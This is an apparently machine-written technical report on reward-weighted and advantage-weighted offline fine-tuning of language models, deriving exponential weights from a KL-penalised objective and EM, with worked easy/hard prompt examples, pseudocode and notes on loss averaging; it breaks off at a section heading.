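# Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted fine-tuning of language models, and the bias toward easy problems

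## Fine-tuning on scored samples: the setting and the terms

Reward-weighted fine-tuning is a way to improve a language model by training it on a fixed collection of its own answers, with better answers given more weight. An engineer samples several answers to each of many questions, scores every answer, and trains the model on them. The training is ordinary supervised learning, with the scores used only to set the weights. In advantage-weighted fine-tuning, the engineer compares each score with the average score for the same question before turning it into a weight. This changes how much of the training goes to questions the model can already answer.

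All the calculations below use the same example. A model answers an easy prompt and a hard prompt ten times each. It gets nine answers right on the easy prompt and one on the hard prompt. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

### The model as a policy

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a finished response gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x), where x is the prompt and y the response. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, use the standard name for this distribution over responses, a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which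 a system learns from rewards. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02, the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. For an existing response, the network computes every term of this sum in a single pass. Writing a new response is much slower because the network must generate the tokens one at a time.

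The methods in this report treat the whole response as a single action, with one reward and one weight. One could instead treat each token as a separate action with its own credit or blame, but Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that this is unnecessary when only the finished text receives a reward. In their experiments, treating the whole response as a single action preserved performance and sped up learning.

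Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average of log π(y|x) over a set of example responses. The weighted log-likelihood multiplies each response's log-probability by a weight before averaging. Setting every weight to 1 gives supervised fine-tuning. Using a weight of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones gives filtered fine-tuning, which many papers call rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

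### Rewards, pass rates and advantages

The reward r(x,y) can come from a checker or from a learned model. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) defines a checker, or verifier, as a program that compares a response's final answer with the known correct one. For code, the checker runs tests, and the reward can have more than two levels. *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of +1 for a program that passes every test, −0.1 for one that fails some, and −1 for one that does not compile. When no program can judge the answer, as with the helpfulness of a reply, developers train a reward model, a second network that learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one.

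Training against a learned reward model risks over-optimisation, in which the policy drifts toward responses that the reward model overrates. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) says that checkers avoid this problem. That claim is slightly too strong, because checkers also make mistakes, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that training amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

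If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, the expected reward for a prompt is its pass rate p(x), the probability that a sampled response is correct. The pass rate depends on both the prompt and the model, so "easy" and "hard" are relative to the model being trained. Chaudhry sampled eight responses to each problem from the base model and classified the problem as easy if six or more were correct and hard if at most one was.

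The responses sampled for one prompt form a group, and the group's mean reward is an estimate of the prompt's pass rate. This estimate is noisy when the group is small. For example, if a prompt's true pass rate is 0.1, ten samples will contain exactly one correct answer only 39% of the time, and none 35% of the time. In the running example, we ignore this noise and treat 0.9 and 0.1 as the true pass rates.

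A baseline is any number subtracted from the reward before training. The advantage of a response is its reward minus one particular baseline, the expected reward for its prompt. For the two example prompts:

| Prompt | Correct out of 10 | Mean reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 |

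A correct answer earns the same reward on both prompts, but its advantage is nine times larger on the hard one.

### The policy gradient and the ordinary baseline

Reinforcement learning aims to raise J, the expected reward of responses that the model itself writes. For one prompt, J is the sum over all responses of π(y|x) r(x,y). Only π depends on the parameters, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. Substituting gives the policy gradient, which the REINFORCE algorithm estimates from samples:

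∇J = E[ r(x,y) ∇ log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from the current π

In practice, one samples some responses, finds for each the parameter change that would make it more likely, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results. This is much like maximizing a log-likelihood weighted by the reward, except that the samples must come from the current model, so every update needs new ones.

Gradient estimates from a few samples are noisy, and the usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. This doesn't change the expected gradient, because the baseline contributes only b times the average of ∇ log π under π, and that average is zero. The probabilities of all responses sum to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of the sum is zero, and this gradient equals the average of ∇ log π.

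A toy version of the easy prompt shows that the baseline cancels out of the average. Suppose a single adjustable number θ sets the pass rate, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of log π with respect to θ is 1 − p for a correct answer and −p for a wrong one, or 0.1 and −0.9 when p is 0.9. Without a baseline, a correct answer contributes 1 × 0.1 and a wrong answer contributes 0, so the average is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With a baseline of 0.9, a correct answer contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and a wrong answer contributes (−0.9) × (−0.9) = 0.81, so the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, which is also 0.09.

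In this case the noise increases, with contributions now ranging from 0.01 to 0.81 instead of from 0 to 0.1. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the expected reward as the baseline that minimises variance. Han and Hu show that this is true only when the reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of the gradient, so the mean reward is a convenient baseline but need not be the best one. On the toy prompt the two are strongly correlated, because the rare wrong answers have the steep slopes. A baseline of 0.1 would make both contributions exactly 0.09 and remove the noise. On the hard prompt, the mean reward slightly reduces the variance, from 0.073 to 0.058.

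The proof also requires that the baseline for a response not depend on that response. The leave-one-out baseline, the mean reward of the *other* responses in the group, meets this requirement, but the group mean does not, because it includes the response's own reward. Using the group mean is harmless here. Han and Hu show that the two baselines give the same gradient up to a factor of (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses, or 0.9 for a group of ten, which adjusting the learning rate can compensate for.

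The common online method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a new group of responses for each prompt and scores each response by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes responses with rewards above their group's mean more likely and the others less likely, with a cap that removes the incentive to change these probabilities too much in one update.

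### When the samples are old

Now suppose the responses to the easy prompt were sampled when the pass rate was 0.9, and training has since raised it to 0.95. The slopes are now 0.05 for a correct answer and −0.95 for a wrong one. Their average over the stored responses is no longer zero, but 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.95 = −0.05, so subtracting a baseline of 0.9 doubles the average update from 0.045 to 0.09.

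In principle, multiplying each response's term by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled makes the average slope zero again. But the ratio for a whole response is a product over all its tokens, and for long responses it can span several orders of magnitude. Engineers therefore clip it, and Han and Hu show that clipping brings back the dependence on the baseline. The weighted log-likelihood doesn't include this ratio, so the choice of baseline affects what the model learns, even when the weight isn't exponential.

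The behaviour policy, written μ(y|x), is the distribution that produced the stored responses. Training is on-policy when μ is the current π. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people who work on preference tuning use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the checkpoint at which training began. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses and draws no new ones during the update. The behaviour policy need not be a model; Wu and colleagues trained on human solutions to programming problems and treated them as samples from an unknown policy.

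Some measure of how far π has moved from μ will be useful. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if P gives positive probability to a response that has zero probability under Q. If training raises the pass rate on the hard prompt from 0.1 to 0.5, and we consider only whether the answer is correct, the divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies gives 0.37, so the order matters.

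### Why train offline, and what it costs

Sampling is often the slowest part of reinforcement learning on language models. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the offline alternative as "infer once, train many". The answers and their scores are saved, so an engineer can try several losses or learning rates on them without sampling again. The two phases can also run on separate machines with standard software. A fixed dataset also removes the feedback loop in which a bad update leads to bad samples, which lead to a worse update. When the loss is a weighted log-likelihood with positive weights, the training code is nearly the same as for supervised fine-tuning.

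Offline training can improve a strong model. Lu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 6,068 difficult mathematics questions from a 32-billion-parameter model. They trained on the stored answers with a reward of +1 or −1, using a loss based on probabilities instead of log-probabilities. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 85.7% to 90.9%, and on the 2025 edition from 84.2% to 85.6%. They report no online run from the same starting model, so it is unclear whether online training would have improved it more.

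Wu and colleagues found that the benefit depended on problem difficulty. On competition-level programming problems, their best offline method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate from 1.42% to 2.67%, while supervised fine-tuning left it at 1.38%. On introductory problems, supervised fine-tuning did better, reaching 9.21% compared with 7.72% for the offline method.

Offline training generates no new responses, so if none of the stored responses contains a good solution, reweighting them cannot supply one. The stored responses also become less like the model's own outputs as the model changes. *DeepSeekMath* compared filtered fine-tuning on stored samples with the same method on fresh samples, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The two performed similarly early in training, when the model still resembled the one that had produced the stored data, but fresh sampling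 did clearly better later.

Chaudhry's experiment gives some idea of the size of the loss. On a synthetic counting task with a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat filtered fine-tuning on stored samples by 10.9 percentage points. Running the filtered method for three rounds, with new samples in the second and third, recovered 3.2 of those points. That gain probably understates the value of fresh sampling, because the filtered method refreshed its samples only twice, while GRPO did so 300 times.

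### Two prompts, one update

*DeepSeekMath* also puts supervised fine-tuning, filtered fine-tuning and GRPO into one formula. Each update is an average of ∇ log π terms, each multiplied by a coefficient, and the methods differ in where the responses come from and what the coefficient is. Offline, the source of the responses is already fixed. The engineer has twenty stored responses, ten per prompt, and has to choose a weight for each.

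Choosing weights within one prompt is fairly intuitive, since correct answers should weigh more than wrong ones. Doubling every weight on the easy prompt would leave that ranking unchanged, but it would also double the easy prompt's influence on the parameters it shares with the hard prompt. Under filtered fine-tuning, nine of the ten responses that pass the filter come from the easy prompt, which the model had nearly mastered. An engineer might instead give the two prompts equal total weight, or favour the hard one because it has more room to improve. How much each prompt should count in the shared update depends on the function that turns a reward into a weight.

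## How exponential reward weights improve a policy

Reward-weighted fine-tuning usually gives a response with reward r the weight exp(r/β), where the temperature β is a positive number that sets how sharply the weight rises with reward. If correct answers have reward 1 and wrong answers have reward 0, then at β = 0.5 a correct answer gets a weight of e², or about 7.39, and a wrong answer gets a weight of 1. These weights come from maximising the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the data.

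### Reward with a price on moving away

Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. The problem is to find the distribution π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖μ)

The objective includes a KL penalty because the stored rewards are evidence only about responses that μ tends to produce, so the engineer knows very little about a policy far from μ. The penalty subtracts β units of reward for each unit of KL divergence, where β is the temperature.

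On the hard prompt at β = 0.5, keeping the pass rate at 0.10 gives zero divergence and a score of 0.10. Raising it to 0.45 gives a divergence of 0.41, so the score is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.41, or about 0.25. At a pass rate of 0.70, the score falls to 0.18. A perfect pass rate scores −0.15 because the divergence is log 10, or 2.30. The score is highest at a pass rate near 0.45.

Calculus gives the exact answer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short proof that uses a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

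r(y) − β( log(π(y)/μ(y)) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), and gathering everything that doesn't depend on y into one constant, gives the tilted target:

π*(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ μ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Z(x) is the mean weight of the prompt's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1.

A zero derivative only marks a candidate for the maximum. To confirm it, rearrange the formula into r(y) = β log(π*(y) Z/μ(y)) and put that back into the objective:

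Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖μ) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so the tilted target π* is the unique best policy.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the same link between the objective and the divergence from π*, and interprets it through Bayes' rule. The old policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and the tilted target is the posterior. exp(r/β) can be a probability only if no reward exceeds zero, but rewards can be shifted to meet this condition because adding a constant to all of them leaves the target unchanged. On the hard prompt, subtracting 1 from each reward gives a likelihood of 1 for a correct answer and 0.135 for a wrong one. The posterior probability of a correct answer is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.135), or 0.45.

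### The two prompts at different temperatures

Dividing the target probability of a correct answer by that of a wrong one cancels Z, so one exact update multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5, the hard prompt's odds rise from 1:9 to 7.39:9, a pass rate of 0.45. The easy prompt's odds rise from 9:1 to about 66.5:1, a pass rate of 0.985.

| β | Factor on the odds | Hard prompt, from 0.10 | Easy prompt, from 0.90 |
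|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching infinity | 1 | 0.10 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.15 | 0.937 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.961 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.45 | 0.985 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 0.86 | 0.998 |
| Approaching 0 | Unbounded | 1 | 1 |

When the temperature β is very high, every weight is nearly 1 and the target is nearly the same as μ. As β approaches zero, the target keeps only the highest-reward responses that μ can produce, in the proportions that μ gives them. With rewards of 1 and 0, this limit is filtered fine-tuning. If training matched the target exactly, filtering would raise the success rate on the hard prompt from 0.10 to 1 in a single round. Real training doesn't produce such a jump because it doesn't match the target exactly.

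When there are only two reward levels, any two positive weights multiply the odds of the higher reward by their ratio, and the exponential uses β to set that ratio. With more levels, the shape of the function matters. Wu and colleagues gave a program a reward of +1 if it passed every test, −0.1 if it failed a test and −1 if it didn't compile. At β = 0.5, the exponential weights would be 7.39, 0.82 and 0.14, so a program that passes every test would get nine times the weight of one that fails a test, which would get six times the weight of one that doesn't compile.

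Any weight that increases with reward raises the expected reward, unless every response earns the same reward. The gain equals the covariance between the weight and the reward under μ, divided by Z. This covariance is positive when the rewards differ and zero when they are all the same. At β = 0.5, the gain is 0.35 on the hard prompt and 0.085 on the easy one.

### Fitting a model to the target

The target is a list of probabilities over every possible text, so nobody can store it or sample from it directly. The engineer has to train a network to imitate it. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, carry out this step for language models by minimising the KL divergence of the target from the model:

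KL(π*‖π) = Σ π*(y) log π*(y) − Σ π*(y) log π(y)

Training cannot change the first sum, so the task is to maximise the second one, Σ π*(y) log π(y). This is an average over responses drawn from π*, and there are none. But π* is μ times a known factor, so an average over responses drawn from μ will do:

Σ π*(y) log π(y) = (1/Z) E[ exp(r(y)/β) log π(y) ], with y drawn from μ

Apart from the constant 1/Z, this is the weighted log-likelihood with weight exp(r/β).

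Of the ten stored answers to the hard prompt, the one correct answer has a weight of 7.39 and the nine wrong answers have a weight of 1 each. More than half of the total weight, 9 out of 16.39, therefore goes toward making wrong answers more likely. The pass rate still rises, because probabilities must sum to 1 and correct answers have 45% of the weight but only 10% of the probability. In the toy model with a single parameter θ, the average weighted slope is 0.739(1 − p) − 0.9p. The slope is positive at p = 0.1, so training raises p until the slope reaches zero at p = 0.45.

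Exponential weights also keep the loss bounded below, because they give even wrong answers a small positive weight. Du and colleagues point out that a negative weight lets the loss fall without limit, since the model can always make a disfavoured response even less likely.

Du and colleagues report that their version beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an offline method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, by 7.16% on average on tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. It also converged more than five times faster than GRPO. For the helpfulness and harmlessness tests, they trained on an existing preference dataset, although the derivation calls for responses sampled from the reference model. The training therefore reweighted the dataset's distribution of responses rather than the reference model's. The result is good evidence that the loss works, but weaker evidence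 that it works by improving the model's own policy.

### Why no importance ratio appears

The policy gradient averages over the current policy π, which changes during training, so using old samples from μ requires the importance ratio π/μ. The weighted log-likelihood instead approximates an average over π*, which stays fixed. Its correction is π*/μ, which equals exp(r/β)/Z because μ is a factor of π* and cancels. The method therefore doesn't require the probability μ gave to a response, so it can train on human-written solutions. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, state the general rule that, for any non-negative weight, the best policy is proportional to μ times the weight.

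Leaving out the ratio means optimizing a lower bound on the expected reward instead of the expected reward itself. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) derives this bound, a weighted log-likelihood, for rewards that are never negative. It is tight only when the policy equals the data policy. The bound follows because any positive ratio t is at least 1 + log t, with equality only at t = 1. Replacing π/μ with 1 + log(π/μ) can therefore understate the expected reward but never overstate it.

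If exp(r/β) replaces the reward, the hard prompt starts with an average of 1.64, and the bound has the same value. The first training step therefore goes in the same direction as the ordinary policy gradient for exp(r/β). At a pass rate of 0.45, the true average is 3.88 and the bound is 2.31. Beyond that point the bound falls, so the update stops there, even though the true average keeps rising until the pass rate reaches 1.

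### The two directions of the divergence

The derivation uses the KL divergence in two directions. The original objective is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π*), while the fitting step minimises KL(π*‖π). Both give the same answer if the model can represent the target π* exactly, but their answers can differ greatly if it can't. Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans (2016), in *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-Appreciated Rewards*, describe the first direction as mode seeking, because it can settle on one good kind of response and omit others, and the second as mean seeking.

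Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, "A then A" and "B then B", and any mixture is wrong. The target π* gives each solution probability 0.5, and we fit a policy π whose second step cannot depend on its first. Minimising KL(π*‖π) gives A and B equal probability at each step, so half of the policy's answers are wrong mixtures. Minimising KL(π‖π*) puts all the probability on one solution, so every answer is correct but the other solution never appears.

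A language model conditions its second step on its first, so it need not make this particular mistake. But the example shows why a model that fits the target imperfectly can earn less reward than the target would. The weighted log-likelihood penalises the model heavily for giving a good stored response very little probability, and much less for giving some probability to bad responses that no one sampled.

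### The older route: reward as the probability of success

The same loss has an older derivation without a KL penalty. Suppose each response succeeds with probability proportional to exp(r/β), and the goal is to make success as likely as possible. If we imagine observing a success but not the response that caused it, we can apply expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical method for fitting models with unobserved quantities.

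The first step of EM works out how likely each response is to have been the cause, given the current policy μ. That probability, q(y), is proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)/β), which is the tilted target again. The second step fits a new policy to q by maximising Σ q(y) log π(y), which is the weighted log-likelihood. The method rests on an inequality that holds for any distribution q:

log Σ π(y) exp(r(y)/β) ≥ Σ q(y) log( π(y) exp(r(y)/β) / q(y) )

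For the q from the first step, the two sides are equal when π is still μ, so any new policy that raises the right-hand side also raises the left-hand side. The second step therefore only needs to increase the weighted log-likelihood, not maximize it.

In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) used this connection to explain the relative payoff procedure, an algorithm Hinton proposed in 1989 that doesn't follow the gradient of the reward. They showed that in some circumstances the procedure is guaranteed to increase the mean return, even when it makes large changes to the parameters.

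Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, applied the idea to robot arms and named the method reward-weighted regression (RWR). EM needs positive rewards because they stand in for probabilities, but the robots' rewards were penalties with no lower limit, so they used an exponential to make them positive. After each round, they also set the temperature β to the weighted average penalty of the recent actions, which sharpened the weights as control improved. This adaptation made learning four times faster in a one-dimensional test. A simulated arm with three joints learned to trace a figure of eight after about two hours of real-time training. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, write RWR with the weight exp(return/β), then add a baseline to the exponent.

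For a single prompt, the two derivations agree. Over many prompts, they differ by the factor Z(x), which is 6.75 for the easy prompt and 1.64 for the hard one. Solving the KL problem separately for each prompt gives the weight exp(r/β)/Z(x). Applying EM to the success rate averaged over all prompts gives exp(r/β), the weight RWR uses. This weight is not divided by Z(x) because an observed success is more likely to have come from a prompt where success is common.

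A good argument for the undivided weight applies when rewards are 1 or 0, because the average of exp(r/β) then increases linearly with the pass rate. If there are plenty of samples from the starting model, any policy that beats that model on the RWR loss has at least as high an average pass rate over the training prompts, even if the network is too limited to match the target. The policy may still do worse on some of those prompts, and the gain has no guaranteed minimum size.

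### Repeated rounds

After one exact update at β = 0.5, the engineer can sample new responses from the improved model, treat it as the new μ, and update again. The second update also multiplies the odds of a correct response by 7.39. This raises the probability of a correct response from 0.45 to 0.86 on the hard prompt and to 0.998 on the easy prompt. A third update would raise it to 0.98 on the hard prompt.

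Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, note that m exact rounds at temperature β have the same result as one round at β/m. This is why 0.86 already appears in the table above, in the row for β = 0.25. Repetition also reconciles the KL derivation, whose solution is a compromise between reward and staying close to μ, with the EM derivation, which has no KL penalty. Nachum and colleagues observe that the optimal policy under RWR puts all its probability on a response with the maximum reward. Repeatedly refreshing μ lowers the effective temperature toward zero, so the policy approaches that optimum.

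Two mild rounds have the same target as one sharp round, but the second mild round uses new samples. On the hard prompt, a single sharp update depends on one correct answer out of ten. In the second mild round, a fresh group of ten would contain four or five correct answers on average, probably not all alike. More passes over the *old* answers can't replace this second round of sampling, because their target stays at 0.45 however long the training lasts.

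Song and Zhu also tested the tilting formula on a real model, Qwen3.5-9B, which they trained for eight rounds on two tasks. One task was choosing which of eight safety tests to run next, and the other was choosing which of twelve steps to take next in a physics problem. With so few options, they could measure the probability of each choice directly and compare its change with the formula's prediction. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.76 on the first task and 0.89 on the second.

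But the model moved much less than the nominal temperature would predict. The fitted temperatures were 3.04 and 3.45 times the nominal values, and Song and Zhu used them to compute the correlations. The experiment is better evidence for the shape of the update than for its size. If β = 0.5 behaved like β = 1.5, the hard prompt would reach only 0.18 after one round. Song and Zhu trained online with a KL penalty, so the factor of three may not apply to weighted log-likelihood, but any run with a limited number of updates can stop short of its target.

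### What the convergence theorem covers

EM guarantees that no round lowers the success rate, but not that the process will avoid getting stuck at a mediocre policy. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proved that, under certain assumptions, the policies approach an optimal one, and that with finitely many states and actions the remaining gap shrinks at least geometrically. The weight is the reward itself, shifted to be positive. If a whole response is treated as a single action, each round multiplies the response's probability by its reward and divides by the expected reward. The expected reward then rises by the variance of the reward divided by its mean, so progress stops only when every response the policy can still produce earns the same reward.

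The theorem uses raw rewards, but it also covers exponential weights when rewards are 0 or 1. For example, adding about 0.157 to both rewards gives weights of 1.157 and 0.157. Their ratio is about 7.39, the same as for exponential weights at β = 0.5.

When a reward is noisy and has more than two levels, as ratings often do, exponentiating it can change which response has the highest average. In a counterexample from Štrupl and colleagues, one action always gets a reward of 1. Another gets 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so it is worse, with a mean of 0.67. Under the weight 3^r, which corresponds to β = 0.91, the first action has an average weight of 3 and the second 3.67, so training favours the worse action. At β = 0.5 the averages are 7.4 and 18.9. Peters and Schaal had assumed that a transformation of this kind would leave the best policy unchanged. A checker that returns only 1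 or 0 avoids this problem even if it is noisy, because the average weight then rises with the average reward.

Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for a language model:

- The proof lets every probability in the policy change independently. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update on one prompt can undo progress on another. Štrupl and colleagues expect convergence to a local optimum at best in this situation. They also remark that fitting errors would count more in states with higher value, which for a language model are the prompts it already answers well.
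- The proof uses true expected values, where an engineer has ten samples. With so few, as Sakhi and colleagues warn, sharp weights can concentrate the policy on a handful of stored responses.
- Every round in the proof draws on the current policy. Offline training has one dataset, and so it gets one round.

The proof also assumes that the starting policy gives every action a positive probability. A language model meets this condition because its output layer gives every token some probability, however small. But many sampling set-ups cut off the least likely tokens, so the stored data come from a policy μ that gives some responses zero probability.

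### What reweighting cannot reach

The tilted target multiplies μ(y|x) by a finite number. If μ gives a response zero probability, the target does too, whatever reward the response would have earned. For any two responses y and y′ that μ can produce, the target's odds are

π*(y)/π*(y′) = μ(y)/μ(y′) × exp( (r(y) − r(y′))/β )

When the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose that on the hard prompt the model solves the problem by a clumsy method 8% of the time and by an elegant one 2% of the time. After one update at β = 0.5, these probabilities rise to 36% and 9%. With more exact updates they approach 80% and 20%, and the ratio stays at four to one. Similarly, if the checker looks only at the final answer, the probability of reaching a correct answer through faulty reasoning grows by the same factor as the probability of reaching it through sound reasoning.

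In practice, the limit applies well before a probability reaches zero. Suppose the model's pass rate on a third prompt is one in a million. Seven exact rounds at β = 0.5 would multiply the odds by e^14, or about 1.2 million, and raise the pass rate to 0.55. But the engineer would need around a million samples to expect one correct answer in the first round. With ten samples, the data will almost certainly contain only wrong answers, all with equal weight, so the weighted loss won't favor any answer over the others.

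The ceiling depends on μ, not on the model being trained. If the stored responses come from a stronger model or from people, as in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, the target can include solutions that the model would almost never write by itself. The ceiling limits the target for each prompt separately. A network that learns a useful technique on one prompt may start applying it to another prompt whose stored responses don't use it. The derivation neither predicts this kind of transfer nor rules it out.

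## Collecting samples and writing the loss

A weighted fine-tuning run needs a file of scored responses and a small change to an ordinary supervised training script. The engineer chooses prompts, samples a group of responses to each one, scores them, removes duplicates, turns the scores into weights and trains for a few epochs, an epoch being one pass over the data. In pseudocode:

```
π ← starting model
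for each round:                      # one round if fully offline
    data ← empty list
    for each prompt x:
        sample K responses from the current π
        score each response with the checker or reward model
        remove exact duplicates
        for each remaining response y with reward r:
            add (x, y, weight(r)) to data
    for 1 to 3 epochs:
        for each batch of B responses in data:
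            loss ← −(1/B) Σ weight · Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)
            change the parameters of π to reduce the loss
```

### Choices in building the data

μ depends on how the engineer samples, including the sampling temperature, which is unrelated to β. At a sampling temperature of 1, the responses follow the model's own probabilities. At lower temperatures, μ is a sharpened version of the model's distribution, and at zero all ten responses to a prompt would normally be identical. The length limit also matters, because the checker marks a good solution wrong if the limit cuts it off before the answer.

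Removing duplicate responses changes the target, because the derivation assumes that likely responses appear often in the samples. Suppose the nine correct answers to the easy prompt include only three distinct texts. After deduplication, the file holds three correct answers and one wrong one. At β = 0.5, the target pass rate is 0.957 instead of 0.985. Without weights, training would lower the pass rate from 0.9 to 0.75. Deduplication stops one repeated answer from dominating the data, but the weights must then favor correct answers strongly enough to make up for the lost copies. Long chains of reasoning are rarely identical, so this matters mostly for short answers.

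The number of epochs matters because the file is a small sample. It contains only one correct answer to the hard prompt, and a model that fitted the weighted loss perfectly would assign that exact text a probability of 45%. The engineer wants the model to learn the method rather than memorise the text, so they stop training after a few epochs.

For a second round, the pseudocode continues from the latest model and uses only new samples. *CUA-Master* (2026), a system for training agents that operate computers, instead restarts each round of filtered fine-tuning from the same base checkpoint and trains on the successful task recordings from all rounds so far, to keep the model from drifting. Pooling samples across rounds makes the steps smaller. On the hard prompt at β = 0.5, new samples alone would move the second-round target from 0.45 to 0.86, but pooling them equally with the first round's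 samples would move it only to 0.74. *CUA-Master* ends with online reinforcement learning to get past the plateau that fine-tuning reaches.

### One weight for every token

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so weighting the response multiplies every token's term by the same number. In a correct answer, the decisive step and any unnecessary ones get the same weight. In a wrong answer with nine sound steps and one mistake, all ten steps get the same low weight. The method separates good steps from bad ones only statistically, when good steps appear more often in high-reward responses.

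The loss has no terms for tokens in the prompt or in the user's turns of a conversation, because the model is not being trained to write them. *On the Generalization of SFT* proposes weighting each remaining token separately, by multiplying its term by the model's current probability of that token. A token with probability 0.01 then counts a fiftieth as much as one with probability 0.5, whatever reward the response earned.

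Even with one weight per response, the engineer has to decide how to average the loss. Suppose filtering keeps nine correct 200-token answers from the easy prompt and one correct 800-token answer from the hard prompt.

| Averaging | What counts equally | Easy prompt's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| By token | Every kept token | 69% |
| By response | Every kept response, whatever its length | 90% |
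| By prompt | Every prompt with a kept response | 50% |

Over a whole dataset, averaging by token differs from the loss in the pseudocode only by a constant factor, so it keeps the target from the derivation. Averaging by response divides each response's log-probability by its length, which in effect replaces the weight w with w divided by the length and so favours short responses. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) quotes this version from the unified formula in *DeepSeekMath*. If the correct answer to the hard prompt has 800 tokens and the wrong ones have 200 each, the correct answer's weight relative to a wrong one at β = 0.5 falls from 7.39 to 1.85, and the target pass rate falls from 0.45 to 0.17. If the correct answer were more than 7.39 times as long as the wrong ones, training would make it less likely.

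The effect of averaging by prompt also depends on the divisor. Dividing by the number of responses kept gives the two prompts equal influence, while dividing by the ten responses sampled leaves the easy prompt with nine times the influence of the other. Similarly, if the code divides by the sum of the weights in each batch, a response's influence depends on which other responses happen to be in that batch.

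### Three ways to turn a reward into a weight

The usual weight functions are keep-or-drop, linear and exponential. They differ most when rewards have more than two levels. Suppose a judge scores three responses to one prompt 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Their shares of the weight are:

| Weight | Score 0.2 | Score 0.6 | Score 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if above 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Linear, r | 11% | 33% | 56% |
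| Exponential, β = 0.5 | 12% | 27% | 61% |
| Exponential, β = 0.1 | 0.03% | 2% | 98% |

Linear weights and exponential weights at β = 0.5 are almost the same here, but they diverge when the scores are shifted or rescaled. Adding 1 to every score flattens the linear shares to 25%, 33% and 42% and leaves the exponential ones unchanged. Doubling every score sharpens the exponential shares as much as halving β would and leaves the linear ones unchanged. An engineer therefore has to choose a sensible zero for the reward when using linear weights and a sensible unit when using exponential weights.

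Linear weights also require nonnegative rewards to keep the loss bounded. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a simple fix, which is to drop every response with a negative reward. This makes the objective bounded again, but it also favors staying close to μ, which limits how far the model can improve before it needs new samples.

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), an early use of exponential weights for chat models, set β too high for the scale of its rewards. It standardised the rewards across the dataset and used β = 5, so a response one standard deviation above the mean got only 22% more weight than an average one. The model therefore imitated poor responses almost as much as good ones. In GPT-4's ratings, RWR averaged 5.62 out of 10, below filtering at 6.05 and plain supervised fine-tuning at 6.45.

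### Why linear weights improve the policy

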